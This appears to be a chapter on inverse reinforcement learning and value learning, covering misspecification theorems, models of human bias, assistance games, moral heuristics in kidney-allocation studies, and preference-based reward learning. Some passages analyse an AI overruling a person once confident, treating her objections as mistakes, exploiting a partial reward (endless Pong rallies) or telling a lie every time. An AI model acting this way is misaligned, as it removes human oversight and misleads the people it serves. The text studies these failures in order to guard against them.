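These examples show that misspecification can do harm, but not how wrong the model must be before it does. Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked this out for the three most common behavioural models, assuming unlimited data. Their weaker standard of success requires the inferred reward to have the same best policies as the true reward, and their stronger one requires it to rank all policies in the same order.

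| Model the learner assumes | Errors it tolerates if only the best policies matter | Errors it tolerates if the whole ranking matters |
|---|---|---|
| The person always acts optimally | None | None |
| Boltzmann rationality | Any pattern of mistakes in which the best actions are still the most likely and no action is impossible | A wrong β |
| Maximum causal entropy | Some, but they have no simple description | A wrong weight on randomness, which has a similar role to β |

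The Boltzmann model does surprisingly well by the weaker standard. Suppose a volunteer can visit one of three people, and visits them 60%, 30% and 10% of the time. If she most often visits the person she has most reason to visit, the learner will correctly identify that person, even if her mistakes don't follow the exponential rule. It may still be wrong about the other two, which would matter if the first person moved away.

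Alice and Bob don't meet this condition. On most days Alice was more likely to wait than to work, although working was better by her own standards. The guarantee therefore covers people who make many different mistakes, as long as they usually do the best thing, but not people with a persistent weakness.

A wrong β is harmless only if the person is equally reliable in every situation, because it then multiplies every inferred reward by the same number, as when doubling β halved the value of giving away a coin. Consider a shop assistant who cares equally about giving the right change and being polite, so that each is worth 1 more to her than the alternative. She is careful with money (β = 3) and gives the right change 95% of the time. She is often tired when she talks to customers (β = 0.5) and is polite only 62% of the time. A learner that sets β to 1 throughout will infer gaps of 3 and 0.5.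 It will correctly infer that she values both, but wrongly infer that she cares six times as much about giving the right change as about being polite.

### Wrong discount rates and wrong worlds

None of the three models is robust to a wrong discount rate or a wrong account of how actions lead to outcomes. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) found that however small the error, the distance between the true and inferred rewards can be at least 0.5, on a scale where 0 means the same ranking of policies and 1 means the opposite ranking. Two unrelated reward functions would be expected to be about 0.5 apart. Skalse and Abate's earlier proof that the models lack this robustness had required the inferred reward to be exactly right, and they had presumed that a slightly wrong discount rate would still give a roughly correct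 ranking.

Suppose a woman is deciding whether to visit a sick friend. Going has a reward of −8 today and 10 tomorrow, when she will be glad she went. Her discount factor is 0.9, so going is worth −8 + 0.9 × 10 = 1, and with β at 1 she goes 73% of the time. A learner that assumes a discount factor of 0.95 can infer any pair of rewards that comes to 1 at that factor. Rewards of −8.5 and 10 would fit, and they are close to the truth. But −37 and 40 would also fit, since −37 + 0.95 × 40 = 1. At her actual discount factor, those rewards come to −37 + 0.9 × 40 = −1, which would mean she would rather not go. If the learner assumed 0.91 instead, the rewards would have to be about −181 and 200 to produce the same error, and a designer could more easily rule out such large numbers. But a designer may not be able to choose a value that close, because, as Skalse and Abate note, published estimates of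 how people discount the future vary considerably.

The error does no harm as long as the machine keeps using 0.95 in the situation where it observed her, because it still decides she should go. But if her gladness now takes two days to arrive, the visit is still just worthwhile by her own reckoning, at −8 + 0.81 × 10 = 0.1, while the machine that settled on 37 and 40 calculates a value of about −0.9.

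Their example of a wrong model of the world uses a grid with a slippery floor. An agent that tries to move right goes straight right, diagonally up and right, or diagonally down and right, each with a probability of one third. One agent might get a reward of 1 for any of these moves. Another might get −1 for moving straight right and 2 for each diagonal, which also averages 1. If moves to the left earn the same rewards with the opposite sign, both agents behave identically on the slippery floor, and both usually try to go right. On a dry floor, where agents move exactly as they intend, the first would go right and the second left. A learner that doesn't realise the floor is slippery will infer that the agent wants to go right, which could be completely wrong.

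False beliefs lead to the same kind of mistake. The woman who went to the closed café thought it was open, but the learner interpreted her behaviour using a model of the world in which it was closed.

Skalse and Abate also considered small errors in the observed behaviour. A person who gives away her coins 51% of the time appears to prefer giving, while one who gives them away 49% of the time appears to prefer keeping them, so almost identical behaviour leads to opposite inferred rewards. This case isn't very worrying, because someone who is nearly indifferent won't mind much what the machine does. But ignoring very small rewards doesn't solve the problem in general. A reward function can contain large rewards that almost cancel out, as in the shaped rewards for the wallet, leaving only a tiny difference to influence what the person does.

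Like the results on transfer, these theorems all describe the worst case. Designers could avoid some of the problems by considering only plausible reward functions, provided that the true one is among them. Skalse and Abate recommend using IRL cautiously, inspecting the rewards it produces and combining it with other sources of information. This advice seems about right for a moral objective, because nobody is likely to have an accurate model of how people succumb to temptation or misjudge the consequences of their actions.

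### Modelling the biases

A designer can describe particular biases and let the learner infer which apply, instead of treating every mistake as random. The learner that Evans and colleagues built considers many possible people, who differ in their preferences, beliefs about which restaurants are open, impatience and reliability, and in whether they are naive or sophisticated. It simulates how each would behave and uses Bayes' theorem to determine which best explain the observed route.

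In one test, a person ate at the doughnut shop twice and at the café once. The learner put the probability that she preferred the café at 59%, because she had gone there by a long route that avoided the doughnuts. A learner that did not model hyperbolic discounting inferred that she preferred doughnuts and treated the café trip as noise. Evans and colleagues showed the same three trips to 50 people, of whom 54% thought that she preferred the café. This is close to the learner's figure, but the margin of error was 7 percentage points, so people may have been evenly divided.

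Evans and colleagues also showed 71 other people a single trip and asked them to explain it. Both the learner and the participants favoured false beliefs and simple preferences over temptation as explanations. But 120 participants who had already seen the person choose the café twice rated temptation as the most plausible explanation. People evidently take biases into account when they interpret one another. Their agreement with the learner doesn't prove that either is correct, and Evans and colleagues list finding a better standard than human judgement as a priority.

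A bias can even make a reward easier to infer, if the learner knows about it. Suppose the learner knows that the naive diner values a doughnut at 4 and has a *k* of 1. She passed up the first doughnut shop, so the café meal must be worth more than 7 to her. She gave in at the second, so it must be worth less than 8. If she had been perfectly patient and gone to the café, the learner would have found out only that the meal was worth more than 4. Lawrence Chan, Andrew Critch and Anca Dragan found the same general effect when they simulated many kinds of irrationality.

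The learner has to assume the right bias, though. If it assumed a *k* of 0.5, it would conclude that the meal was worth between 6.4 and 6.7, well below the true value of 7.5. Skalse and Abate report that Chan and colleagues also found large errors in the inferred reward when the behavioural model was wrong, and smaller errors when it was closer to the truth.

Another approach is to learn the biases from data. Suppose a designer knows what people want in some tasks, for instance because they are trying to win a game. The learner could observe their mistakes in those tasks, build a model of how they plan, and use it to infer their rewards in other tasks. This avoids having to infer both biases and rewards from the same observations. But it assumes that people make the same kinds of mistakes in both settings, and someone who plays a game impatiently may be patient with her children.

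In 2019, Rohin Shah and colleagues tested whether such learning was practical. They used a neural network to represent the person's way of planning, and found that a learned planner could produce better rewards than a wrong assumption about the person's biases. But the network planned less accurately than the exact methods it replaced, and the resulting loss was greater than the gain from learning. Better networks might change this. Skalse and Abate say the study learned the behavioural model and the reward in two separate steps, and report that it ran into significant practical difficulties.

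### Letting the person teach

The methods so far treat the person as someone to observe. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed *cooperative inverse reinforcement learning* (CIRL) in 2016 to make her an active participant. Their assistance game has the following parts:

- a set of states, and separate sets of actions for the human and the robot
- probabilities of moving between states, which depend on what both of them do
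- a set of possible values for θ, which stands for what the human wants
- a reward function *R*(*s*, *a*ᴴ, *a*ᴿ; θ), where *a*ᴴ is the human's action and *a*ᴿ is the robot's
- a starting probability for each state and each value of θ, and a discount rate.

The human and the robot share a reward that depends on what the human wants (θ), so she has a reason to reveal it and the robot has a reason to find out. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that the human shouldn't always act as she would alone, because another action may be more informative to the robot.

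For example, suppose a volunteer at a food bank values each parcel for a family at 0.52 and each one for a pensioner at 0.48. She has time to pack two parcels before a robot takes over. The robot can then deliver 90 parcels to one group, or 50 to each group, because dividing the work makes better use of the stock. If she ignores the robot, she will pack two family parcels, which are worth 1.04, instead of one of each, which would be worth 1. But the robot will learn only that she values family parcels more. If it started by treating every split of one point of value between the two kinds as equally likely, its average estimate for a family parcel will now be 0.75, and it will deliver 90 parcels to families. These are worth 0.52 × 90 = 46.8 to her.

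If she instead packs one parcel of each kind, and the robot takes this to mean that she values them about equally, it will deliver 50 to each group. Those 100 parcels are worth 50 to her, so she gives up 0.04 in her own packing and gains 3.2 from the robot's deliveries.

Teaching can thus make up for how little an ordinary demonstration reveals, but the robot then needs a model of how people teach, and that model may also be wrong. If the volunteer didn't know the robot was watching, and packed one of each because she had picked up two different labels, the robot would mistake her choice for a deliberate lesson. Some people are also bad teachers, or would rather not spend time teaching a machine.

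### When it pays to defer

An uncertain machine can also ask for approval before it acts, like the household robot with the stack of papers. Suppose an action has a 0.6 probability of being worth +10 to a person and a 0.4 probability of being worth −20, and doing nothing is worth 0. Acting without asking has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2. If the machine asks someone who knows whether the action is good, she will allow it only when it is worth +10, so asking has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 = 6.

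Now suppose that she makes the wrong decision a quarter of the time. She will allow a good action with a probability of 0.75 and a bad one with a probability of 0.25, so deferring is worth 0.6 × 0.75 × 10 − 0.4 × 0.25 × 20 = 4.5 − 2 = 2.5. The machine should still defer to her, but the result depends on how confident it already is that the action is good:

| Machine's probability that the action is good | Act without asking | Defer to someone who knows | Defer to someone who errs a quarter of the time |
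|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | −2 | 6 | 2.5 |
| 0.8 | 4 | 8 | 5 |
| 0.9 | 7 | 9 | 6.25 |
| 0.95 | 8.5 | 9.5 | 6.9 |

Deferring to someone who is always right is never worse than acting alone, however confident the machine is. If the person is wrong a quarter of the time, overruling her is better by the machine's own estimate once its confidence exceeds about 86%. This would be sensible if that confidence were justified, but a machine with the wrong model of her behaviour may be very confident and wrong. It would then stop deferring in exactly the cases where her objection was most useful. It would also overrule her too readily if it underestimated her reliability.

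### When the true reward is not among the options

A machine can be uncertain only among the reward functions its designers let it consider. If the true reward function isn't one of them, more evidence may make the machine confident in a wrong one.

The woman with the coins usually gave to hungry strangers but slightly preferred to keep her coin when the stranger wasn't hungry. A machine that doesn't record hunger can't discover this. After 100 choices, its 95% range for the value of giving was 0.6 to 1.5. After 10,000 choices with the same proportions, the range would shrink to between 0.95 and 1.04. The machine would then infer with near certainty that she wants to give a coin to the next stranger, even if he isn't hungry. It would have no reason to ask her, because by its own estimate there would be nothing left to learn. Her overall rate of giving wouldn't reveal the error either, because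 the reward function the machine rates most probable would predict that 73% rate exactly.

If she objected, a well-designed machine might treat this as a sign that its list was incomplete. A machine that can't consider this possibility would have to treat her objection as a mistake, however often she repeated it. Designers can reduce the risk by including more features and more kinds of reward function, and by keeping the machine somewhat uncertain about all of them. But a longer list makes the calculations harder, and no designer can be sure it includes everything that matters to people.

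In *AssistanceZero* (2025), Cassidy Laidlaw and colleagues applied assistance games to a version of the video game *Minecraft* with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals, training an assistant to help people build structures. The assistant uses a neural network to predict both what the person will do and what reward she is pursuing, then plans its own actions under this uncertainty. In a study with human players, it reduced the number of actions players needed to finish a building. This is a considerable advance on small grids, and it suggests that assistance games may not be limited by computing power. But the goal is always an arrangement of blocks, which the designers know how to describe, and the assistant still depends on a model of how people behave while they build.

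## How do people's own moral rules of thumb affect the inference?

Most behavioural models in inverse reinforcement learning assume that people weigh every relevant consideration but sometimes make mistakes. But people facing hard moral choices often rely on moral heuristics, which ignore some of those considerations. A learner that doesn't account for such a rule may treat its effects as random error or infer a preference that the person doesn't have, as it might with a diner who splits the bill equally. Even a learner that recognises the rule has to work out whether the person values what the rule protects or only uses it to save effort.

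### Thresholds, tallies and prominent features

Much of the evidence comes from studies that ask people which of two patients should receive a kidney. Suppose patient P would gain 20 years of life from the transplant, has no dependents and has waited two years. Patient Q would gain 10 years, has two dependents and has waited three years.

Someone who decides by the *most prominent feature* compares the patients on the feature that matters most to her and considers the others only if there is a tie. If years gained matter most, she picks P. Someone who uses *tallying* counts how many features favour each patient and ignores by how much, so she picks Q by two to one. A *threshold* turns a quantity into a yes-or-no question. If the person who tallies counts waiting time only once it reaches five years, neither patient gets a point for it, and her tally becomes a tie.

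### Do moral heuristics lead people astray?

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein and the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer disagree about how much to trust moral rules of thumb. Sunstein's *Fast, Frugal, and (Sometimes) Wrong* (2005) argues that people use heuristics in moral matters and that these lead to moral errors. The rule against lying, for example, works well nearly all the time, but someone who applies it when a lie would save a life has probably made a mistake.

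Gigerenzer, whose essay Sunstein was answering, defends what he calls fast and frugal rules, which need little time and information. He points out that ignoring information can make a decision more accurate as well as quicker, for instance when the information is unreliable. Researchers who share his view suspect that many of the errors psychologists report come from unfamiliar laboratory problems, and that the same rules work better in ordinary life. But Gigerenzer offers these rules as descriptions of what people do, and denies that they are moral ideals.

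The dispute is harder to settle for morality than for matters of fact. Someone who guesses which of two cities is larger by asking which one she has heard of can check the populations afterwards, but she can't look up whether she should have kept a promise. A utilitarian may regard promise-keeping as a rule of thumb for promoting welfare, while his opponent regards utilitarianism as a rule of thumb that usually gives the right answer. Sunstein replies in *On moral intuitions and moral heuristics* (2005) that we can identify some moral errors without endorsing any contentious moral view. That seems right for the lie that saves a life, but it helps less with the kidney, because reasonable people disagree about whether a patient with three children should come before a patient with one.

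Someone designing a learner can combine the two positions. If Gigerenzer is right about how people decide, the learner's behavioural model needs to include heuristics to interpret their choices. That doesn't mean a machine should pursue whatever the heuristics recommend, and Gigerenzer doesn't claim that it should.

### How people explain their choices

Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, interviewed 20 adults in the United States about who should receive a kidney. The participants imagined they had joined a hospital committee writing new rules. They discussed which facts about a patient should matter, then thought aloud as they chose between two patients in each of three cases.

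Half of the participants used thresholds or treated some feature in another non-linear way. Three considered only whether a patient had dependents, not how many. One of these explained that losing a parent causes enormous suffering whether it happens to one child or to two. Several participants counted waiting time only once it reached about five years, because the interviewers had told them that patients survive on dialysis for an average of 5 to 10 years.

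In one case, a patient with a dependent would gain 10 years and a patient without dependents would gain 20. Two participants each used a different single feature to decide. One found the choice very difficult and eventually chose the patient who would gain more years. The other felt that the advantages cancelled out and chose the patient with the dependent because that patient had waited longer.

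Participants seldom followed a simple rule strictly. One counted three advantages for one patient against two for the other, then added that dependents and years of life mattered more, a difference that a strict tally would ignore. Two said that a patient's children mattered only if the children, or the patient, were young.

Keswani and colleagues also described five ways of deciding to participants and asked which came closest to their own. Most chose giving each feature a weight and comparing the totals, and some said they had been trying to do this. But when the interviewers asked for the weights, participants could say only which features counted for more. The answers are hard to interpret because many participants confused how they had decided with the policy they would recommend.

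Four of the 20 participants changed their opinions during the interview. One had said the hours a patient could work after the transplant shouldn't matter, but then began to use them as a sign of quality of life. Six were unsure of their judgments, and some participants said more information about the patients might change their minds.

All of this evidence consists of stated choices, not observed conduct. Nobody received or lost a kidney because of an answer, and people may not decide the way they say they do. An IRL system that observed a real transplant committee could learn from decisions with real consequences, but it would usually have to infer the rules without hearing anyone explain them.

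### When the same person gives different answers

The interviews can't show whether a participant would have made the same choice a week later. *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues, 2024) tested this by asking people the same kidney questions in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Each session had 60 questions, including six pairs of patients that came up every time. The researchers changed the order of the patients and of their features to make the repeated pairs harder to recognise.

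Boerstler and colleagues measured *stability* as the share of a person's answers to a pair that went to the patient she chose more often, so the lowest possible score is 50%. In the larger of two studies, with 52 people analyzed, average stability was at least 99% for three easy pairs and 86% to 88% for three hard ones. Only five people gave the same answer every time to all six pairs. In the smaller study, with 19 people, stability was about 90% for the one pair that really divided them. People therefore went against their usual choice in roughly 10% to 15% of their answers to hard questions. Boerstler and colleagues cite similar results from earlier research on sacrificing some people to save others, in which 8% to 20% of participants changed their answer.

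How close the decision was helps to explain why people sometimes went against their usual choice. Boerstler and colleagues estimated how much weight each person gave to each feature and used these weights to score the patients. In the hard cases, people with a smaller gap between the two scores tended to be less stable (a correlation of 0.43). Haste doesn't seem to be the cause, because people took longer over the answers that went against their usual choice in the hard cases. For one pair, they averaged 13.7 seconds on those answers and 9.1 seconds on their usual ones. The number of differences between the patients doesn't explain much either, because all five features differed in one of the easy pairs as well as in all three hard ones.

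Boltzmann rationality roughly predicts this inconsistency in people's choices. With β at 1, picking one patient over another 86% of the time implies a reward gap of ln(0.86/0.14) ≈ 1.8, while picking that patient 99% of the time implies a gap of about 4.6. A learner that uses the Boltzmann rule can therefore account for a good deal of inconsistency without assuming that anyone's values have changed.

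If the learner gets only one answer to each question, as in most surveys, it will still get the person's less usual answer to a hard question about one time in seven. Easier questions don't solve this, because nearly any plausible set of weights leads to the same answers to them. Boerstler and colleagues point out that close calls provide the most information about how a person decides, and answers to these are also the least stable.

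People might also change how they decide from day to day. The researchers fitted a separate model to each person's answers in each session, then compared the models' predictions for every pair of patients. Models of the same person from different sessions made the same prediction for about 80% of pairs. For models of different people, the figure was surprisingly close, at about 74%. For comparison, the researchers simulated a person who always follows one fixed rule. Models of that person made the same prediction for 88% to 89% of pairs, presumably falling short of 100% because one session contains too few answers to learn the rule exactly.

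Boerstler and colleagues take the difference between 80% and 88% as evidence that people decide differently from one session to the next. That is possible, but the simulated person made no random mistakes. Such mistakes would also make a real person's models agree less often, even if the person's weights stayed constant, so we can't tell from the comparison how much of the difference comes from a real change.

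The changes of mind in the interviews look different, because at least some participants revised their opinions while giving reasons. A learner that averaged their earlier and later opinions would treat these revisions as noise. It might do better to give more weight to the later opinions, provided the person had found a better reason and hadn't just grown tired of the questions.

### A choice that no weighted sum explains

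Random mistakes become less of a problem with more data, but a threshold rule produces the same pattern every time. Suppose patient A has 3 dependents and would gain 6 years, while patient B has 1 dependent and would gain 8 years. A woman who checks only whether each patient has any dependents finds that both do, so she compares the years gained and picks B. A linear score that gives 1 point per dependent and 0.5 per year gained comes to 3 + 3 = 6 for A and 1 + 4 = 5 for B, which ranks A higher.

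Different weights would fix this case. With 0.5 points per dependent and 1 per year, A scores 7.5 and B scores 8.5. But suppose the same woman also prefers a patient with one dependent who would gain 2 years to a patient with no dependents who would gain 10. In a weighted sum, that choice implies that one dependent is worth more than eight years. Her choice of B over A, which put two extra years ahead of two extra dependents, implies that one dependent is worth less than one year, so no positive weights fit both choices.

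A linear learner would have to treat one of her choices as a mistake. Which one would depend largely on which kind of pair was more common in the data. If most pairs compared patients with and without dependents, the learner would probably give each dependent a high weight and then pick A for her, although she would have picked B.

### Editing the features before adding them up

Cousins, Keswani and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment*, propose a model with room for such rules. It describes a choice between two patients in two steps:

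1. An *editing rule* converts each feature of each patient into a number. It might leave the feature as it is, ignore it, apply a threshold, or make each extra unit count for less than the one before.
2. A combining rule compares the edited numbers for the two patients and gives the probability of choosing each.

If *hᵢ* is the editing rule for feature *i*, and *Aᵢ* and *Bᵢ* are the two patients' values for that feature, the basic version is

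$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \sigma\left(\sum_i h_i(A_i) - \sum_i h_i(B_i)\right)$$

The function σ is an S-shaped curve that turns a difference in scores into a probability. One choice of curve gives the Bradley-Terry rule, the two-option form of the Boltzmann rule.

For the woman in the example, the editing rule for dependents could give a patient 100 points for having any dependents, and the rule for years could give 1 point per year. A then scores 106 and B scores 108, so the Bradley-Terry rule predicts that she picks B 88% of the time. In her other choice, the patient with a dependent scores 102 and the patient without one scores 10, so the model correctly predicts that she picks the patient with a dependent. Years can't outweigh the 100 points for having a dependent, so the model also captures her order of priorities.

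The learner can find a threshold without being given its location. It learns a number for each value a feature can take, and these numbers must never change direction as the feature increases. A threshold then appears as a jump followed by a flat stretch.

Cousins and colleagues derive the model from axioms about how a person's choice probabilities fit together:

- *Complementarity*: the order in which the patients appear makes no difference, so the probabilities of choosing A over B and B over A add up to 1.
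- *Weak transitivity*: the probability of choosing A over C follows from the probabilities for A over B and B over C.
- *Codomain span*: for any patient and any probability between 0 and 1, there is some other patient over whom the person would choose the first with that probability. This is a technical condition that the proof needs.
- *Noninteractive compositionality*: the effect of changing two features at once follows from the effects of changing each alone.
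- *Conditionally interactive compositionality*: a weaker alternative to the previous axiom, which allows some features to alter how the person reads the others.

The first three axioms imply that each patient has a score and that the probability of choosing one patient over another depends only on the difference between their scores. For example, under the Bradley-Terry rule, someone who picks A over B 73% of the time and B over C 73% of the time has two score gaps of about 1, which add up to about 2, so she should pick A over C 88% of the time. The fourth axiom splits each score into one part per feature, as in the formula. Replacing the fourth axiom with the fifth lets an editing rule depend on context, which would fit the participants who counted children only if the patient was young.

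These axioms are weaker than those of classical choice theory, but they still exclude some of the rules people use. Tallying can lead a person round in a circle, as with these three patients:

| Patient | Dependents | Years gained | Years waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 3 | 5 | 4 |
| Y | 2 | 15 | 2 |
| Z | 1 | 10 | 6 |

Someone who counts advantages picks X over Y, Y over Z and Z over X, by two to one each time. No set of scores can reproduce this cycle, because X would have to score higher than Y, Y higher than Z, and Z higher than X. The model can represent a tally that gives each patient points separately, such as one point for having any dependents, but it can't represent every tally that compares patients directly.

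### How accurately does the model predict choices?

Cousins and colleagues tested the model on the kidney choices that Boerstler and colleagues had collected, using 15 people from one study and 40 from the other. They also simulated five people who followed heuristics reported in the interviews. One of these simulated people used the rule in the example and broke remaining ties by waiting time. For each person, real or simulated, they trained the model on 70% of the choices and tested it on the rest. The table gives the average share of choices predicted correctly.

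| Model | First study | Second study | Simulated people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-step model | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.89 |
| Logistic model (a weighted sum) | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.85 |
| Generalised additive model (a smooth curve for each feature) | 0.87 | 0.84 | 0.88 |
| Small neural network | 0.89 | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| Random forest (many decision trees combined) | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.87 |
| Single decision tree | 0.83 | 0.79 | 0.82 |
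| Bradley-Terry with a neural network for the scores | 0.90 | 0.78 | 0.77 |
| Drift-diffusion (a psychological model that also uses response times) | 0.89 | 0.88 | not tested |

On the simulated people, the two-step model was clearly better than the weighted sum and slightly better than the smooth curves. This was a favourable test, because the researchers designed the model with these kinds of heuristics in mind. The model beat both the weighted sum and the small neural network for every simulated person except the one who only tallied.

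The two-step model and the weighted sum predicted real people's choices almost equally well. Either the participants used fewer thresholds than the interviews suggest, or thresholds seldom changed which patient they picked. In the second case, a learner could predict nine choices out of ten and still be wrong about pairs like A and B. None of the models could be expected to reach 100% accuracy, because people sometimes choose differently when they see the same pair again.

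The stronger argument for the two-step model is that people can read its editing rules. For one participant, a patient's first dependent made a large difference, while a second added little. The learned rules also showed that years gained mattered to this participant only when a patient had no dependents. The weighted sum showed neither pattern, though it was nearly as accurate for this person (76% versus 78%). Cousins and colleagues acknowledge that they still need to find out whether users understand and trust such descriptions. Asking participants whether they recognise the rules as their own would also be useful.

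### Is the rule of thumb a value or a mistake?

If the yes-or-no question about dependents is part of what the woman values, a machine acting for her should give the kidney to B. If she cares about every child and asks the question only to simplify the decision, the machine should perhaps choose A, since it can easily count children. As with the coins, her past choices fit both explanations, so the designer has to assume that the threshold is part of either her reward function or the planner.

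The interviews suggest that the right assumption varies from person to person. The participant who said that the suffering is enormous for one child or for two had thought about the threshold and was defending it. A learner that corrected the threshold as a mistake would be overruling a moral view. The participant who chose the patient with more years to gain reported doing so "in a spot of indecisiveness", which sounds more like a way to end a difficult decision. Those who said they were trying to weigh all the features might also welcome help doing so.

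One way to find out is to show the woman what her rule implies. If she still prefers B after learning that the rule gives no weight to A's two extra children, that is good evidence that the threshold reflects her values. If she says she hadn't noticed, it probably doesn't. Designers could also give her more time or a clearer display. She should then use the rule less often if she relied on it only to save effort, but keep using it if it is her considered view. None of the three kidney studies ran this experiment. Boerstler and colleagues recorded how long people took to answer, but did not vary the time allowed.

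A change in the facts can also show what value a rule serves. The participants who counted waiting time only from about five years based that threshold on what they had heard about survival on dialysis. If better dialysis kept patients alive for 20 years, these participants would presumably move the threshold, because they care about the danger to the patient. A machine that had learned the five-year threshold as a value in its own right would keep using it. The rule is a sensible way to pursue a value given certain facts, so a machine needs to know both the value and the facts to apply it correctly.

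Designers make some of these decisions when they choose a model. Because of complementarity, the two-step model treats a tendency to pick whichever patient is on the left as noise, and hardly anyone would object to that. Under weak transitivity, it also treats the circular tally as a deviation, which is more debatable. The editing rules preserve thresholds whether or not the person endorses them. Cousins and colleagues themselves ask whether such a model aligns a machine with how people actually decide or with an idealised version of it.

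For many pairs of patients, the decision is the same whether a machine treats the threshold as a value or as a shortcut. The machine could therefore ask only about pairs like A and B, where the decisions differ. If these are also close calls for the person, it may have to ask more than once, on different days.

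## Which shortcuts use cheaper evidence than demonstrations?

Some inference shortcuts skip part of the calculation IRL requires, and others replace demonstrations with evidence that is easier to get, such as answers to simple questions or the state in which people left a room.

### Copying what people do

*Behavioural cloning* uses ordinary demonstrations but never infers a reward. The learner adjusts its policy to make the person's recorded actions as probable as possible in the situations where they were taken. For the woman with 100 coins, this only requires counting her choices, and the learned policy gives a coin away with a probability of 0.73. The designer doesn't need a discount rate, β or a model of what her actions lead to. The method only assumes that the machine should do what she did in similar situations.

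Copying a person's choices is safer than maximising a reward inferred from them when that reward is wrong. If a learner infers that giving a coin is worth 1 more than keeping it, a machine that maximises this reward will give away every coin, while one that copies the person still keeps 27 in 100. If keeping those coins was a mistake, the copy repeats it. But maximising a wrong reward takes the error to an extreme, whereas a copy seldom does anything much worse than people already do.

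This holds only in situations like the recorded ones. A copy that goes wrong on 1% of its steps has only a 37% chance of completing 100 steps without an error, and after the first error it may be in a situation that no demonstrator faced. For example, a machine that has copied very polite people may not have learned to apologise, because those people never needed to. Cloning also fails when nobody can demonstrate the behaviour. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot with many joints and a body quite unlike a human's. Nobody could demonstrate how to allocate hospital beds across a whole country either, since no single person makes those decisions.

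### Asking which of two clips is better

People can often recognise good behaviour that they couldn't demonstrate. Christiano and colleagues therefore showed people pairs of video clips, each one or two seconds long, of a simulated robot or a computer game. The person could prefer one clip, call them equally good, or say that she couldn't compare them. Three processes ran at the same time:

1. The agent acted, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted its policy to earn more of the predicted reward.
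2. A program selected pairs of clips from the agent's recent behaviour and sent them to the person.
3. A neural network adjusted its predicted reward to fit all her answers so far.

The network predicts her answers by adding up the reward over each clip and applying the Bradley-Terry rule to the totals. In practice, Christiano and colleagues used several networks, and their program selected the pairs on which the networks' predictions differed most. They also assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, however obvious the answer is. If people choose one clip 93% of the time, the inferred gap in reward between the clips is about 2.6 under the plain rule and about 3.8 with the allowance for random answers.

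With 700 answers from people, the method nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning on eight simulated robotics tasks, without access to the true reward. With 900 answers, which took less than an hour to give, a simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips. Results on Atari games were more mixed. In one game, the agent trained on human answers never got past the first level, possibly because short clips of that game are confusing.

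People have to keep giving answers as the agent's behaviour changes. When the researchers collected answers only at the start of training, an agent playing the tennis-like game *Pong* sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which led to endless rallies. The agent was maximising the output of a reward network that had captured only part of the goal.

For moral questions, a more serious limit is that people can judge only what they see. Christiano and colleagues removed the usual penalty for large joint forces from the reward in their robotics tests because someone watching a clip can't see those forces. A viewer also can't see whether the person in a clip gave consent, or whether someone is breaking a promise made last week. When a person said two clips were impossible to compare, the researchers left the pair out of the data. That is reasonable for backflips, but in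 a moral survey it would remove the dilemmas people find hardest.

*B-Pref* (2021), a benchmark for this kind of learning, warns that ignoring people's systematic biases could lead to poor inferences about what they prefer. Combining many people's answers is also a problem. Suppose 60 out of 100 people think an assistant should tell a certain white lie and 40 think it shouldn't. The Bradley-Terry rule treats the 40 objections as noise and gives a reward gap of ln(0.6/0.4) ≈ 0.4 in favour of lying, the same as for one person who is close to indifferent. An assistant that maximises this reward will tell the lie every time.

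Language model developers use the same method with written answers instead of clips, usually after training the model to copy human text and example answers. The same limits apply. For example, a person who can't tell which of two medical answers is correct may choose the more confident one, and the learner will then infer that people value confidence.

### One rule for many kinds of evidence

A comparison is a choice between two options that the person can see. In *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020) argue that many other signals are choices too, although the person may never see a list of options. To interpret a signal, a designer specifies the set of options *C* and a *grounding* ψ, which translates each option into robot behaviour that a reward function can score. The Boltzmann rule then gives the probability of choosing option *c*:

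$$P(c \mid R) = \frac{e^{\beta R(\psi(c))}}{\sum_{c' \in C} e^{\beta R(\psi(c'))}}$$

When an option could lead to several behaviours, the formula uses their average reward. The table shows how Jeon and colleagues apply it.

| Evidence | Options | Behaviour that each option stands for |
|---|---|---|
| A comparison | The two clips | The behaviour in the clip |
| A demonstration | Everything the person could have done | The same behaviour |
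| Switching the robot off | Pressing the button or leaving it alone | Stopping where it is, or carrying on |
| An instruction | Everything the person could have said | Any behaviour consistent with the instruction |
| Praise or punishment | Praise or punishment | What the robot did, or what the person expected it to do |
| A written reward | Other rewards the designer could have written | What the robot does in the test environment under that reward |
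| The state of a room | Other states the room could be in | The possible histories that end in that state |

A robot should interpret an instruction by considering what else the person could have said. For example, a robot could obey "Do not go into the water" by standing still forever, but someone who wanted that would presumably have told it to stand still, so that is probably not what they meant.

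A learner can combine signals by multiplying their probabilities, provided they are independent given the reward. It can also calculate which kind of evidence would be most informative. In the environments that Jeon and colleagues tested, demonstrations were most useful at first, when the robot had little information, and comparisons were more useful later for fine-tuning. MORAL, the method that learned to rescue people on a grid, uses them in that order. The kind of feedback a person chooses can also be informative. If a nurse switches off a care robot when she could have told it to slow down, she probably thought the situation was urgent.

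The learner can go wrong by imagining options that the person didn't have. If the nurse doesn't press the button, the formula treats her inaction as a choice to let the robot continue. But she may have been in another room, or afraid of breaking expensive equipment. A learner that overlooks this will mistake her inaction for approval, much like assuming that the canteen still had curry. Jeon and colleagues acknowledge that with a wrong model of the person, a robot could infer a worse reward than a designer would have written by hand.

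### Treating a written reward as evidence

Writing a reward is also a choice. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) describes a hypothetical engineer, Alice, who wants a robot to reach a target quickly, preferably over dirt instead of grass. She writes a reward that works well on the terrain she has in mind. The robot later encounters lava, which she forgot to mention, and drives into it.

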